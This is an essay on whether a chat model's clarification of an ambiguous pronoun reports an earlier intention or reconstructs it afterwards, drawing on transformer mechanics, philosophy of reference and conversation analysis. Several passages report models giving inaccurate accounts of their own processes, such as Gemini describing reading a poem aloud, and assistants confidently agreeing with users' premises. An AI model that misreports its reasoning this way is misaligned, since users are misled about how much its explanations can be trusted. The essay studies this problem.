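# When a language model says what it meant: report of an earlier intention or fresh guess

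## The question, and how a chat model produces its replies

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Its sentences can be ambiguous, and users who notice this often ask what the model meant. The model nearly always answers, but it is unclear whether the answer reports an earlier intention or is a fresh guess.

A user is laying out a slide with a chart and a table, and the model advises, "Move the chart next to the table; it is too wide." The user asks what "it" was, and the model replies that it was the chart. The original sentence allows either reading. The chart may be too wide for its current spot and have to move, or the table may be so wide that the user must narrow it before the chart can fit beside it. The thing a word picks out is its referent, and the model's reply is a clarification, a later statement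 of what an earlier expression referred to.

### Three accounts of one answer

The reply may be a report. In that case, something in the model selected the chart over the table when the model wrote "it", and the model now answers "the chart" because of that selection. People usually understand each other's "I meant" this way.

The answer may instead be a reconstruction that the model works out afterwards from the words and their context. The sentence opens with the chart, and being too wide for its place is a good reason to move a chart. A colleague who read the conversation on the user's screen could reason the same way and would probably give the same answer, despite having had no part in writing the sentence.

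Alternatively, there may have been no fact at the time of writing that selected one object over the other (the referent was not "determinate"), so the reply settles the matter for the first time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an early statement of this view, arguing that a model playing twenty questions commits to no object at the start and produces one only when the player gives up. Some philosophers reach a similar view from the theory of reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) starts with a speaker who says that a bat is stuck in the window. Her intentions settle whether she is talking about the animal or the sports equipment, and without such intentions, nothing would settle what a model's words refer to. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also ties reference to intention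 but argues that chatbots' words are meaningful.

### Two separate questions

Whether anything fixed the referent at the time is a separate question from whether the later answer depends on it. Suppose the model's internal state did select the chart. The model could still produce its reply by rereading the sentence and picking the likelier reading, which is also the chart. The reply would then be correct without depending on the earlier state.

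Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, draws this line by separating accuracy from grounding. A model's description of its own state is grounded if a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey notes that a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same test. In the slide example, the test is what the model would have replied if every visible word had been the same but the internal state behind "it" had selected the table. The reply is a report if it would have changed to "the table", and a reconstruction if it would still have been "the chart".

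Lindsey also requires that the state influence the description internally, not through text the model has already produced. With a pronoun, the state that selected the chart as the meaning of "it" may also have shaped the surrounding words, and a reader can infer the state from those words. The state can then affect the reply through text that anyone can read, which doesn't meet Lindsey's requirement.

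Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept chains of that kind. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two, and they allow a model to infer one of its settings from the style of its output. Lindsey's stricter condition is more useful for the question of what "it" referred to, because a bystander could make the same inference from the text. Some self-descriptions fail even the looser definition. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem, the account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do.

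### What a user does with the answer

Someone who hears "I meant the chart" usually takes it as a statement about the past from the only one in a position to know, so the user shrinks the chart and leaves the table alone. If the answer reports an earlier intention, it adds information that the original sentence lacked. If it is a reconstruction, it is a second reading of the same sentence. That reading may be very good, but it rests on evidence the user already had, and asking again adds no independent confirmation. If nothing determined what the sentence referred to, the reply is new advice worded as a statement about the past, and the user would do better to ask whether a narrower chart would improve the slide.

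The difference matters more in other settings. Suppose a model summarises a contract with the words "the supplier must notify the buyer before its insurance lapses", and the user asks whose insurance it meant. If the model answers only by rereading its summary, the user needs to go back to the contract.

The One Useful Thing newsletter piece *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* warns that asking a chatbot to explain its earlier output is natural but will "guarantee a lie". That is too strong for ambiguous words, because a reconstructed explanation can be correct. The warning does apply to the phrase "I meant", which suggests that the chatbot remembers an earlier intention.

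### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Choosing between these accounts requires some knowledge of how the program works. A chat model produces text using a large language model, which handles text as tokens. These may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The chat model produced the advice about the chart and the table this way, one token at a time.

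*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a single step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The softmax function turns these scores, written z, into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

With the temperature τ at 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises "cat" to about 0.86 (the paper gives a rougher 0.90), while raising it to 2 lowers "cat" to 0.50 and raises "car" to 0.19. The software can also take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Identical inputs then produce identical outputs.

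The model produces the clarification by the same procedure. After "I meant the", the tokens "chart" and "table" each have some probability, and with sampling on, a random draw decides between them. If "table" has a one-in-four probability, a user who regenerates the reply a few times will probably see the model claim to have meant the table.

### Hidden states

The model might represent a referent in the computation that turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the model revises through a stack of layers. Barolo puts the number of layers at 12 to more than 100, with 126 in the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or activations.

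At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets one position in the text draw on others. The position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position it can draw on. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector it takes in. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but ends with very different vectors in the two. Attention can also connect a pronoun to its referent, so hidden states are the obvious place to look for a fact that selects the chart over the table.

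In chat models this information flows only from left to right. The state at "it" can draw on "chart" and "table" but not on "is too wide", which the model has not yet written. So the time of the utterance spans several tokens. The state could be evenly balanced between "chart" and "table" at "it" but favor one of them at "wide", because of the added words.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets out the order of causes. The tokens so far and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) determine the model's hidden state, which determines the scores. The software then selects a token and adds it to the sequence. Randomness enters only at this selection. Two runs with exactly the same tokens up to "wide" therefore have the same hidden states up to that point, and if the state selects the chart in one run, it selects the chart in the other. That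 choice would be context-determined, meaning that the preceding text and the weights already settle it. A run-specific choice, one that differs between reruns of the same context, can arise only from a difference in the tokens drawn.

Suppose two runs share every token until the reply, and then one names the chart and the other the table. Random sampling during the reply made the difference, not an earlier choice, though the model's state may still have favoured the chart in both runs. Shkolnikov calls the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed "deferred commitment". Getting the same reply every time doesn't prove there was an earlier choice either, because the user's question adds tokens and changes the state before the answer begins.

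On at least some commercial models, outsiders can no longer run the cleanest version of this comparison, in which the randomness is switched off until the last reply. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the version of the company's programming interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

### The conversation as one growing text

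A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, although the user sees separate turns. Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue as a growing context in which the user's words are interleaved with the model's. Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that by default their program must send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and it bills the earlier tokens as input again even when its servers store the conversation. Providers can keep intermediate results to save computation, but the model can produce a reply from the text alone.

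Anthropic lets developers write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so the earlier turn may not come from the model. A developer could write the sentence about the chart and the table, add the question about "it", and receive an answer as fluent as any other. Since a person wrote the sentence, no state of the model determined what "it" referred to at the time, and the answer can only be a reconstruction. Text that someone else writes as part of a model's reply is called a prefill. Anthropic uses the term only for text at the end of a request, which the model then continues. Its models from Claude 4.6 onwards don't accept prefills there, but they still accept hand-written earlier turns.

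Many current models, however, write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. OpenAI does not show users this reasoning, and Anthropic shows at most a summary written by a different model. If the reasoning behind the advice contained the words "the chart overflows its column", a later answer could draw on a written record that identifies the chart, even though the user could not see it. The hidden reasoning could also differ between two runs with identical visible text, so it could record a choice specific to one run. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that an agent could record its secret object in a hidden monologue.

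Whether the model still has the record of its reasoning when the user asks depends on the model and on the developer's settings. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it when it is available. Anthropic's recent models also keep it if the developer's program sends it back, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and older Haiku models drop it once the turn is over.

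### Base models and assistants

Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about what "it" refers to, a base model might continue with the next question of a grammar exercise. A prompt written as a script can get it to play one side of a dialogue, but the assistants most people use have also gone through post-training. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then collect human rankings of alternative answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the first model to make answers with high predicted rankings more likely.

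Both kinds of training affect how a model uses the words "I meant". The training text includes many people's accounts of their own thinking, and Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model can imitate such accounts the same way it produces any other text. Barolo observes that post-training also inclines assistants to agree with a user's premises. A user who asks what "it" referred to assumes that the word referred to something, and answering "the chart" looks more helpful than saying that nothing had determined what it referred to. An assistant could therefore give the same confident reply whether it was reporting what it had meant, reconstructing it, or deciding for the first time.

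## How a human speaker's words come to refer to one thing

The rules of a language are almost enough to determine what some words refer to. "I", for example, refers to whoever is speaking. Pronouns such as "it", demonstratives such as "that", descriptions such as "the man in the corner" and names that many people share depend on more than these rules. Many philosophers think the speaker's intentions supply the rest, while others appeal to the speaker's gesture, the structure of the conversation, or what a hearer could work out.

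The sentence about the slide is also a good test for these theories when a person says it. Maya tells Tom, "Move the chart next to the table; it is too wide." She has the table in mind and wants Tom to narrow it. Tom thinks she means the chart. The theories disagree about what "it" referred to, and about how Maya could be wrong when she tells Tom what it referred to.

### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

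Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated two uses of the verb "mean". In the first, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the second, three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice called the second kind of meaning "nonnatural" and explained it through what people intend.

Grice reached his definition by testing conditions on examples. In one, someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, so a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. Even this is too weak. Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention. But the head would convince her even if she did not recognise it. Grice made the same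 point with a photograph that shows a husband his wife's intimacy with another man. It would raise his suspicions even if he found it by accident, whereas a drawing of the scene would do so only if he thought the artist was trying to inform him. Grice counted the drawing as nonnatural meaning, but not the photograph.

In a 1969 paper Grice set out the definition in separate clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if, for some audience, the speaker intends:

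1. the audience to respond in a certain way, for example by forming a belief;
2. the audience to recognise that the speaker intends this;
3. the audience to respond in that way on the basis of this recognition.

Maya intends Tom to believe that the table is too wide, to recognise that she wants him to believe it, and to believe it partly because he recognises this. So she meant something about the table even though Tom misunderstood, because she can mean something without achieving what she intended.

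For Grice, a speaker can intend something without putting it into words, so Maya can have intended the table without saying "the table" to herself. He thought explicit plans were fairly rare, and that even they were not conclusive, because a speaker who has announced an unusual use of a familiar word may slip back into the usual one. Where there is no plan, people judge intentions in speech much as they judge other intentions. They assume the speaker is using words normally, and they look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

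On this account, she is wrong about what she meant only if she is wrong about her own intention, as she would be if she said the next day that she had meant the chart. Grice also noticed that when a philosopher has to explain an unclear passage in an earlier work, the answer may be "more like a decision" about how to take the words and may not rest on memory. He thought such cases were few.

### Having one thing in mind

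Grice's definition covers whole utterances. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, looked at how a speaker picks out a particular thing within one. Someone who finds Smith's mutilated body and exclaims "Smith's murderer is insane" is talking about whoever killed Smith. Donnellan called this the attributive use of a description. In the referential use, the description is only a tool for getting the audience to think of the person the speaker has in mind. For example, a speaker might say the same words about Jones after watching him behave oddly at his trial for the murder.

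The two uses have different results if Smith in fact killed himself. The person who found the body has called nobody insane, but the person in the courtroom has still said something about Jones, who could fairly complain about it. Similarly, a guest at a party who asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" has asked about a particular man, even if his glass holds only water. But if the head of a teetotallers' union asks the same question after hearing a rumour that a man is drinking a martini, and nobody is, the question is not about anyone.

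Donnellan held that the speaker's intentions determine how a description is used. The speaker need not believe the description is true of the person. A visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper can still refer to him by asking the man's followers whether "the king" is in his countinghouse.

Donnellan thought reference fails only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a speaker sees a figure in the distance and asks whether the man carrying a walking stick is the professor of history. If the stick is an umbrella, the question is still about that man. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thought the speaker has still referred to the rock, although the question has no straightforward answer. Reference fails only if the figure is a trick of the light and nothing is there, because the speaker then can't say of anything, "That is what I was referring to."

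Like Grice's, this approach implies that Maya used "it" to refer to the table, because she had the table in mind. But this moves the problem from her word to her thought, since we still need to know what makes her thought about the table. In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, Devitt (2020) lists Stephen Schiffer, Kent Bach, Stephen Neale and Jeffrey King among those who hold that speakers refer to whatever they intend to refer to. He asks what makes an intention about one thing rather than another.

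Devitt prefers a causal explanation. When someone sees a man and says "He is great", "he" refers to that man because seeing him caused the thought the words express. Given that causal link, a further intention to refer is unnecessary. If Devitt is right, Maya's words refer to whichever object prompted her thought. Perhaps she had just noticed that the table ran over the edge of the slide. She could later be wrong about which object it was if she misremembered what she had noticed.

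### What a speaker cannot intend

Alfred MacKay objected to Donnellan in 1968 that if reference depends on what the speaker has in mind, any word could seemingly refer to anything. A speaker who wants a book could apparently ask for "the rock" and refer to the book. MacKay compared the view to Humpty Dumpty's claim in *Through the Looking-Glass* that words mean whatever he chooses.

Donnellan replied in the same year that intending is more demanding than wanting. A normal adult can flap their arms on request but can't do so with the intention of flying, because they don't expect it to work. Similarly, a speaker can't say "It's cold here" to the next person who enters the room and mean that it is hot, because the speaker has no reason to expect the hearer to understand the words that way. Donnellan adapted this example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Teaching material from the Open University also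 defends Grice by arguing that people form intentions only where they see some chance of success, whereas Humpty Dumpty merely chooses what his words mean. Grice had made a similar point in 1957, when he said that the speaker assumes some chance that the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention will help produce the intended effect.

Maya can therefore intend the table by "it", because Tom might well work that out. She could not intend the office window unless something had led her to expect him to think of it. This restriction is weak because it depends on her expectations, even if they are mistaken. If she overestimates how clear she is being, she still refers to the table.

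### Speaker's reference and semantic reference

Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) separates the question of what a speaker's words refer to from the question of what the speaker refers to, which Donnellan had answered together. In an example of Kripke's discussed in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, one burglar tells another that the police are around the corner. That is what the words mean, but the speaker may also mean that it is time to leave. Kripke extended this contrast to reference. The semantic referent is what the words pick out under the rules of the language. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent.

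In Kripke's best-known case, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but both speakers are talking about Smith. Kripke thought each speaker has a general intention to use the name for Jones and a specific intention to talk about the man in view. Each speaker wrongly believes that these intentions pick out the same man.

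Kripke used the distinction to weaken Donnellan's case against Bertrand Russell's theory, on which "the F" applies only to something that is uniquely F. If a community adopted a language in which descriptions worked exactly as Russell claimed, its members would still mistake water for a martini and call the man drinking it "the man drinking a martini". The same behaviour in English therefore cannot show that Russell was wrong about English. Kripke called his conclusions methodological, and they leave open which theory of descriptions is correct.

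A speaker can therefore be wrong about what she meant by a pronoun or about what the pronoun referred to. If Maya meant the table but the rules of English assign her "it" to the chart, she is right to say that she meant the table but wrong to say that the word referred to the table. The questions "What did you mean?" and "What did 'it' refer to?" then have different answers, although people usually treat them as the same question.

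Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues that Kripke gave no good reason to distinguish speaker's reference from semantic reference. He also notes that if followers of Grice used Kripke's definition of the speaker's referent to explain semantic reference, the explanation would be circular, because the definition already mentions the semantic referent. The definition also has trouble with Donnellan's example of a visitor to a usurper, who calls the man on the throne "the king" without believing that he is the king.

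Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds "public reference", the object that cues available to everyone indicate the speaker is referring to. In the courtroom, the conversation so far and the speaker's intention both point to Jones, so it is hard to tell which of them makes people feel that the remark was about Jones. Maya's sentence separates the two, because the public cues point to the chart but she intended to refer to the table.

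### When the gesture goes astray

A speaker can also intend one object and point at another. David Kaplan imagined pointing, without turning to look, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had long hung, and saying that it was a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Unknown to him, someone had replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, then the American vice president. Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about Agnew's picture, even though he had meant Carnap's. He did let intention settle smaller uncertainties. A father who points at his son also points at the boy's jacket and at the dog behind him, and he refers to whichever one he intends to point at.

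Kaplan later changed his view and held that a "directing intention" fixes the referent (Reimer 1991, *Demonstratives, Demonstrations, and Demonstrata*). This is the speaker's intention to point at a perceived object on which he has focused. The gesture then only helps the audience, as speaking slowly and loudly might, so pointing slightly off target doesn't change the referent. The view covers objects that the speaker perceives, so it doesn't directly apply to the Carnap picture, which Kaplan wasn't looking at.

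Reimer defends Kaplan's earlier view with further cases. In one, she sees her keys on a desk beside her officemate's, reaches for her own but grabs the wrong set, and says, "These are mine." She was attending to her own keys and meant those, so on his later view she has said something true. Yet the officemate would be right to answer that those are not Reimer's keys. In another case, sudden paralysis stops a speaker from pointing or even glancing at the dog she means by "that dog". Reimer argues that the phrase then refers to nothing.

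The keys case is harder for Kaplan, but it doesn't show that intention is irrelevant. Reimer intended to talk about the keys she had spotted and also about the keys in her hand, which she wrongly thought were the same ones. Her intentions conflict, and the theory needs a rule for which one counts. The paralysis case is less convincing, because people often say "that dog" without any gesture when only one dog is barking.

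Suppose Maya is looking at the table when she says "it", but her finger lands on the chart. On Kaplan's later view, she refers to the table, as long as her attention is on it. On his earlier view, the gesture determines the referent, so she refers to the chart. In that case, she could be clear about her intention and still be wrong about the referent, and a recording of her hand could prove her wrong.

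### Rules of discourse instead of intentions

Maya may not have pointed. Stojnić, Stone and Lepore (2017) argue in *Discourse and logical form* that linguistic conventions settle the referent even then. Convention ties "I" to one feature of the situation, who is speaking, and they think it also ties "he" and "it" to features of the situation.

At each point in a conversation, the things under discussion are ranked by prominence. According to Pagin's summary in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, a pronoun refers to the top-ranked individual that matches it in gender, person and number. Each new stretch of talk can change the ranking. Pointing at something raises its rank, and on this theory the gesture is part of the utterance's linguistic form. Coherence relations, which are the ways one sentence bears on another, also change the ranking. The linguist Jerry Hobbs gave the example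 "John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination." The second sentence explains the first, and "he" is John. If the second sentence were "He should change the combination", it would state what follows from the first, and most readers would take "he" to be Bill.

In Maya's sentence, the chart is the object of the verb, and the words after the semicolon most naturally give the reason for moving the chart. On that reading, the chart is what goes at the top, so "it" refers to the chart even though she was thinking of the table. If she insists that "it" referred to the table, she is mistaken about English, and Tom can correct the mistake as well as she can.

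Yet the sentence can also be read the way Maya intended. A defender of the rules can say that on this reading the two parts of the sentence stand in a different relation, which puts the table at the top. The sentence would then be structurally ambiguous, and something would have to determine which structure Maya used, most obviously her intention. The defender can still answer that her intention determines only the structure, and that the grammar then determines the referent. This answer is technically consistent with the theory, but the choice between the chart and the table again depends on Maya.

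Nowak and Michaelson (2019), in *Discourse and method*, raise the general objection that the theory hides its appeals to facts outside language instead of doing without them. Pagin thinks that reasoning that balances several constraints plays a large role, and convention a smaller one. Kaufmann, in *From Coherence Relations to the Grammar of Pronouns and Tense*, examines examples from English, Serbian, German and Japanese and finds no compelling case that coherence relations determine what a pronoun refers to. Prominence clearly helps hearers guess what a speaker meant, but the evidence that it determines the referent by rule is much weaker.

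### A reasonable hearer's view

Jeffrey King holds, in papers from 2013 onwards, that an object is the semantic value of a pronoun or demonstrative if the speaker intends it to be and a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew what the participants took for granted would recognise that intention. The object is still the semantic value if the actual hearer is too distracted or slow to recognise the intention.

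Whether Maya's "it" referred to the table depends on what came earlier in the conversation. If she and Tom had spent five minutes complaining about the table's extra columns, a reasonable hearer would see that she meant the table, so "it" referred to the table even though Tom missed it. If nothing had prepared Tom, a reasonable hearer would not see that she meant the table, so the table fails the test. The chart also fails, because Maya did not mean the chart. The word then has no referent, and Maya is wrong to say that it referred to the table, although she did mean it to.

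King's condition is stricter than Donnellan's because it requires the speaker's expectation of being understood to be reasonable, while Donnellan required only that she have that expectation. The stricter condition fits the ordinary complaint that a speaker "didn't actually say that". Its drawback is that a small gap in the context can leave a sentence without complete content, even when the speaker knew exactly what she was talking about.

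### When nothing singles out one referent

All the versions of Maya's case so far assume that she had one object in mind, but speakers often have nothing so definite. In a 1995 paper, Stephen Schiffer described two people at a lecture who watch a well-known author stagger to the podium. One says, "The guy's drunk." On a theory like Russell's, "the guy" must be short for a fuller description, such as "the man at the podium" or the author of a certain book. The speaker had no reason to prefer one of these descriptions to the others, so she doesn't seem to have meant any single proposition. Yet it is clear which man she was referring to, so an utterance can have a determinate referent without expressing a determinate proposition.

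Ray Buchanan argued in 2010 that speakers in ordinary talk often don't have one specific proposition in mind. Suppose the host of a party says, "Every beer is in the bucket." He doesn't mean every beer in the world, but he may not have chosen between every beer at the party, every beer the hosts bought and every beer for the guests to drink. His friend can understand him by thinking of any of these. Buchanan concluded that the host means a type of proposition, and that the friend understands him by arriving at some proposition of that type. This view gives up the part of Grice's account in which the speaker wants the hearer to form a specific belief.

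Schiffer argued in 2017 that almost every utterance is vague and that Grice's programme cannot accommodate vague speaker meaning. He added that the rival programmes do no better.

King's own theory faces the same difficulty, because it requires a single object that the speaker intends and a hearer could recognise. His 2021 book is about what he calls felicitous underspecification, in which a context-sensitive word lacks a unique value but nobody finds anything wrong with the remark. Suppose two hikers stop on a ridge and one says, "It's colder here than I expected." "Here" might mean the spot where they are standing, the ridge or the whole mountain. On King's view, the word has a range of candidate values, and the hikers can carry on talking without choosing between them.

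In lectures published in 2020, John MacFarlane explains such looseness as indecision. Someone who calls an apple "large" has usually not decided how big an apple must be to count. The speaker has left this practical question open because nothing yet depends on it, and there is no hidden cut-off to discover. The remark still carries information because it rules out combinations of a small apple and a high cut-off. Speaker and hearer can agree on this much and settle the cut-off later if they ever need one.

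These accounts work best when the candidates lead to roughly the same action. The friend will go to the bucket on any of the readings, and the hikers will put on their coats. The chart and the table call for different actions, since narrowing one does not narrow the other. Suppose Maya noticed that the slide was overcrowded and said "it is too wide" without considering which object was at fault. If she would be happy for Tom to shrink either, her advice may still work, because he learns that something has to get narrower and can solve the problem by picking one. But she has not referred to the chart, even if he picks it, because nothing about her at the time selected it over the table.

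Maya might still have tried to refer to one of them by thinking "whichever of these is too wide." Donnellan discussed a similar case. Suppose someone said in 1960 that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative, with no idea who that would be. The description picked out Barry Goldwater, who later won the nomination, but Donnellan denied that the speaker had referred to him, because the speaker had nobody in particular in mind. In the same way, if only the table was too wide, Maya's thought would pick out the table even though she had neither object particularly in mind. If both objects were too wide, or the fault lay only in how they fit together, her thought would pick out neither.

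So people can communicate without a unique referent in mind, and their words can even single out one thing that they haven't thought of. But speaker's reference, in Donnellan's or Kripke's sense, requires a particular thing that the speaker wants to talk about. Maya's later statements can't easily establish whether she had one. Donnellan linked failure of reference to cases where the speaker isn't willing to pick out anything as what she was referring to. If Maya was undecided, she might still readily say "the chart" when Tom asks, and even believe it. Her answer would then be a decision of the kind Grice described. Asking sooner might not help, because Tom's question could prompt her to decide.

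## How people clarify what they meant in conversation

When Tom asks Maya what "it" referred to, he is doing what conversation analysts call repair, a term for all the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. People do this every few minutes. Conversation analysts study detailed transcripts of recorded talk, which show what prompts a speaker to say "I meant" and how the other person responds, but not what the speaker had in mind. Scholars disagree about whether "I meant" describes an earlier thought or commits the speaker to one reading from then on.

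### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) introduced many of the terms that later work uses. They chose "repair" over "correction" because much repair involves no mistake. For example, a speaker who stops to search for a friend's name has nothing to correct.

The talk that causes the problem is the trouble source. Someone starts a repair by marking the trouble, and the repair usually succeeds. The person who starts it may not be the one who completes it. In one transcript, Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, then starts and completes a repair herself by saying "I mean his own frames". In another, Ken mentions "that waiter over there", Al starts a repair by asking "Waiter?", and Ken completes it by answering "Waitress, sorry." A listener can also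 complete a repair that the speaker started, for example by supplying a name that the speaker can't remember.

Speakers can start a repair during the turn that contains the trouble, just after it, or once the other person has replied. Listeners nearly always start one in the next turn. In an unpublished manuscript from about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff ranked these opportunities by how often people use them. Most repairs start in the original turn, fewer in the listener's next turn, and fewest in the speaker's turn after that.

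Speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a feature of how conversation is organised, not necessarily something people want. Speakers get the first chance to fix their own words. Listeners often pause briefly before starting a repair, which gives the speaker another chance. They then usually just point out the problem, even when they know the right word, as Al clearly did when he responded to "waitress" with "That's better." Listeners who offer a correction often phrase it as a question. When Lori says that single beds are "awfully thin" to sleep on, Ellen asks, "You mean narrow?"

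Speakers therefore normally get to say what they meant. This gives Maya's answer more standing than a colleague's guess, but it doesn't show that she knows something the colleague couldn't work out. Al, for example, could have made the correction himself but left it to Ken.

### How listeners ask for a clarification

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied repairs started by listeners in 12 languages from eight language families. The languages included English, Mandarin, Lao, the Ghanaian language Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. The team recorded informal conversations between relatives and friends and found 2,053 such repairs in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes.

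On average, three kinds of question made up 92% of the cases in each language:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without saying what it is.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", suggests an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

People tended to ask the most specific question they could. The estimated probability of an open request was 39% in undisturbed talk but 78% when noise had interfered. If the first question didn't solve the problem, the next one was usually more specific. Specific questions also save the original speaker some work, because the answers are shorter. An open request typically makes the speaker repeat the whole sentence, while an offer may need only "yeah".

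The kind of question also affects how much the answer reveals about what the speaker meant. If Tom asks, "What is too wide?", Maya has to name the object herself. If he asks, "You mean the chart?", he has named it for her, and she can say yes even if she had neither object in mind. A user who asks a chat model "Did you mean the chart?" has suggested the answer in the same way.

The figure of 1.4 minutes applies to face-to-face talk between people who know each other. Written exchanges may work less smoothly. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that Reddit users commonly start repairs but often don't complete them.

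### "No, I meant ..."

A listener who misunderstands without noticing has no reason to ask anything, so the speaker finds out only from the listener's reply. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) calls the speaker's correction third-position repair, because it follows the original words and the reply that revealed the misunderstanding. The correction usually comes immediately after the reply, but the reply may come much later in the conversation than the original words.

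One of his transcripts comes from a Civil Defense headquarters, where a press officer, Annie, needs information for the media. She asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, "Which ones are closed, and which ones are open?" Annie doesn't say what the "ones" are. She evidently thinks the question is clear enough, since she stops there.

Zebrach doesn't notice a problem either. He replies "Most of them," then points and says "This, this, this." Annie can tell from his answer that he is talking about shelters.

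She replies, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," rejecting his interpretation and then saying what she meant. Zebrach says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, checks that she wants to know about the closed roads. She confirms, and he begins again with "Broadway". Her correction gives him another chance to answer the original question, which Schegloff considers the main purpose of a repair at this point.

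A complete third-position repair has four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker says "no", accepts any apology or excuse that the misunderstanding prompted, rejects the mistaken interpretation ("I don't mean ...") and then restates or explains the original words ("I mean ..."). Speakers often leave parts out. Annie, for example, didn't say "no" and had no apology to accept.

In her remark about the shelters, she was probably not reporting what she had been thinking when she asked the question. She may not have thought about shelters until Zebrach pointed at them. To reject his interpretation, she had to work out from his answer how he had taken her words. So a clarification can include fresh interpretation even when the speaker remembers exactly what they meant.

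According to Schegloff, a speaker must recognise a misunderstanding before correcting it through third-position repair. In one call to a radio show, a man with a suspended driving licence says that he works at a driving school, and the host seems to take him for an instructor. When the host asks what he does at the school, the man can't see the point of the question and says, "Excuse me?" He explains that he is not an instructor only after some more confusion.

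The words "I mean on the roads" are more likely to be a report of what Annie meant earlier. She was collecting information for the media, corrected herself immediately, and had no obvious motive to change her story. But she could also have worked out the answer from her reason for asking. Schegloff warns against treating such words as direct evidence of mental events. For example, "oh" usually presents something as news to the speaker, but a woman in another transcript says it about something she had evidently worked out several turns earlier.

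Bystanders can make these repairs too. In a New York furniture shop, Vic asks his fellow janitor James whether he got his "thing" today, meaning a tax refund. James jokes that he keeps his thing with him all the time. Vic starts to object, but Mike, who works in the shop, is already saying "No, no, no" and "He means that thing." Mike knew what Vic meant only from what he could see and hear.

Sometimes the listener clarifies what the speaker meant. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He then asks for one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says, realising that he did not just want to look at hers. Marty only has to say "Yeah". Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. The listener interprets what the speaker meant and the speaker confirms it, as with Tom's question "You mean the chart?"

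### Whether "I meant" describes or commits

Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, uses "intentionalism" for the view that a speech act, such as an assertion or a request, consists in acting with an intention to affect a hearer. Grice's theory is the classic example. On this view, "I meant the table" most naturally describes the intention Maya had when she spoke, and that description is false if she had no such intention.

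Geurts (2019), in *Communication as commitment sharing*, argues that communication is mainly about negotiating commitments rather than conveying intentions and beliefs. In every speech act, the speaker makes a commitment to the hearer to act on some content, and these commitments help people coordinate their actions. Applied to clarifications, this suggests that when Maya says "I meant the table", Tom is entitled to narrow the table without her complaining afterwards, and that this could hold whatever she had been thinking.

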